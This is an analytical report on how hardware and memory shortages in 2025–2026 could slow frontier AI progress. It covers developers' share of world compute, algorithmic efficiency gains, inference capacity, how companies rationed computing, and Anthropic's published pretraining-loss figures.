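Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that the compute leading developers don't use likely goes to users including smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and AI systems for images, biology and robotics. The leading developers can grow by taking compute from these users.

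### How long a rising share can protect a developer

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's installed total tripled. In a simplified case from Epoch AI, the two largest users together start with 20 percent of world capacity and keep growing at OpenAI's rate. Their share rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 percent within five.

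A shortage would use up this room sooner. The table extends Epoch AI's scenario to slower growth in world capacity, still assuming that the two users' computing grows fourfold.

| World capacity grows each year | Share of the first year's new capacity the two need | Years until they use 80% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30% | 4.8 |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 2.9 |
| 1.8-fold | 75% | 1.7 |

In the slowest case, the two companies would need more chips in the second year than the whole world would produce. Starting with 16 million H100-equivalents, they would need another 38 million that year, but only 23 million would be made. To make up the difference, they would have to take over chips that other companies were already using.

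Anthropic has done this on a smaller scale. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal required no new chips. Long-term cloud contracts limit how often developers can do this.

Once a developer's share of the world's computing capacity stops rising, its own capacity can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling twice would bring spending to $4 trillion in 2029, nearly 4 percent of today's world economy. If spending rose more slowly, capacity could still grow, though at a lower rate, because even flat spending adds chips every year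 and the chips keep improving.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better software lets a developer reach a given capability with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a shift in the curve that relates a model's capability to its training computation. If a new method needs a third of the operations, a developer can train as if it had three times as many chips. Hardware and efficiency therefore multiply:

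growth in effective compute = growth in hardware × growth in efficiency

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of the lower ones. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the prices of open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold.

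*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate, but for the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached.

Suppose a severe shortage cut hardware growth from 2.5-fold a year, the rate since 2024, to 1.8-fold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute, normal hardware growth | Effective compute, slower hardware growth | Slowdown (log scale) |
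|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 36% |
| 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 5.4-fold | 16% |
| 6-fold | 15-fold | 10.8-fold | 12% |

A logarithmic scale suits this comparison because capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor. With sixfold efficiency gains, progress that would have taken two years takes a little over three months longer. A developer whose share of world capacity was rising would be delayed even less.

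### Whether efficiency gains need computing too

The calculation's weakest assumption is that efficiency would improve just as fast with fewer chips. Researchers find better methods partly by training many trial models, and with fewer chips they could run fewer trials. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

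A formula in Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a way to size the problem:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Davidson uses it to ask whether automated research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of hardware, but it also applies to a milder shortage. If *r* is constant and computing is the only research input, efficiency growth slows by the same 36 percent as hardware growth, and effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If computing provides half of the growth in research inputs and researchers' labour the other half, effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year, a slowdown of 24 percent. With sixfold efficiency gains, the plausible slowdown is therefore 12 to 36 percent.

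Efficiency can also depend on hardware because some methods save more computation in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The switch reduced the computation needed about 6-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold in runs of 10¹⁷. If training runs had stopped growing, much of that benefit would never have appeared.

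Davidson expects this effect to be small when companies measure efficiency from one model to the next. In a hypothetical example, a company triples its training computation and finds an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. If computation had stayed at the old level, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Hardware shortages have at most slowed the growth in computation, so they should reduce the gain by less than this difference. This view depends partly on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

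In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of their computing from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In their illustrative example, this research starts at 64 percent, so the limit would cut its computing by about three quarters. No component shortage so far has caused a cut close to that size.

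AI systems now do part of AI research, which may make that research depend more on chips. Anthropic told prospective investors in autumn 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted an investigation by the evaluation group METR as evidence that Anthropic had already passed that threshold. AI agents can replace scarce researchers, but they run on accelerators. Epoch AI found in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month. If that continues, computing will make up a larger share of research input, and the effect of a shortage will move towards the 36 percent end of the range.

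Chinese developers have worked with much less hardware for years, so their progress offers a rough check on these calculations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a sevenfold difference in hardware equals about nine months of growth.

The observed gap is shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, four months behind the closed frontier in June. In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model, from China's Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, argues that limited computing holds them back and that they stay close by training on the outputs of American models and exploiting gaps in export controls. Training on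 a stronger model's outputs helps a follower through a shortage but would not help the leading developer.

### Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models

The most detailed statement from inside a developer is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. It gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training; lower loss means better prediction. The article responded to similar figures from OpenAI.

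According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above that level.

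This is surprisingly little computation, since the 2024 trend for the largest training runs would have passed 10²⁷ operations by late 2026. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, though. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's discussion of the figure on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

Anthropic's older models show that capability can rise without a better pretraining result. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning. This later stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, also needs chips.

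Kaplan called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Consistent with this, the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 hours at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit rate. A shortage would therefore restrict experiments and service to customers long before it made a 10²⁶-operation training run impossible.

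All the figures for loss and training computation come from Anthropic. The company has a policy reason to publicise them, because it wants regulators to lower the threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

### The capacity to run models

Inference capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power, the usual measure, grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI calculates the higher figure from chip sales and an index that also counts memory.

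Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why memory matters so much, using the example of the open model Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. A model processes a user's whole prompt at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the rack must read the model's weights from memory again for each token. The weights occupy 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so each reading takes at least 0.87 milliseconds.

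A rack can read a model's weights once for many users, but it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. Agents work with long records, so faster memory lets a chip serve more agents even if its peak arithmetic rate stays the same. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory therefore especially hurts inference.

In May, Epoch AI expected the number of tokens that the world's chips could produce with a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. Token use at Google and across the industry was growing about tenfold a year. If demand kept growing at that rate, the ratio of demand to capacity would nearly triple each year, and it would more than double even if capacity grew 4.6-fold.

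It is harder to say whether demand had already passed supply. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. Its estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion. Demand could therefore have been anywhere from eight times supply to one-hundredth of it, in which case supply would have been enough for more than four years at those growth rates.

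The tenfold growth also counts tokens that companies actually processed, so they must have had spare capacity or used models that were cheaper to run. Cheaper models do not necessarily reduce the need for chips, though. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing so much faster than efficiency that total spending keeps rising.

### How AI companies rationed computing

According to CNAS, a developer short of computing capacity can tighten usage limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse service. Anthropic's stricter peak-hour limits for Claude are the clearest case, since customers could see them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity", but this is the company's own description and does not identify the missing input.

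Rental prices are stronger evidence because many buyers and sellers set them. Epoch AI reported in May that prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If so, the largest developers were shifting part of the shortage onto everyone else who rents accelerators. CNAS warns that academic researchers could be priced out. The US programme that gives them computing access received $30 million for fiscal 2026, while five large technology companies planned to invest about 23,000 times as much.

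Anthropic caused some of its own shortage. Its cloud bill in both 2024 and 2025 was a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim quotes Amodei saying in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals, and argues that the company had underestimated demand.

Anthropic raised its spending on computing from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. Even if its prices rose 30 percent, it was buying about two and a half times as much computing six months later, during a shortage of both memory and logic wafers. A developer with enough revenue could evidently still get more chips.

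Limits on customers' use of AI may have protected research, so they do not necessarily show that research slowed. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If a developer with that split received 10 percent less computing than planned, it could keep its research computing at the planned level by cutting inference by 20 percent.

There is much less evidence that shortages have led developers to delay models or make them smaller. CNAS lists smaller models as a possible response to a shortage, but its example of the trade-offs is Anthropic's usage limits. A developer may also choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, whether or not chips are scarce.

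Released models kept improving throughout 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, based on METR's own tests of public models. On Anthropic's internal index, scores rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 186.3 in November.

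On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would voluntarily postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its model weights. By comparison, in the calculation with sixfold efficiency gains, a year in which hardware grew 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold would delay progress by about seven weeks.
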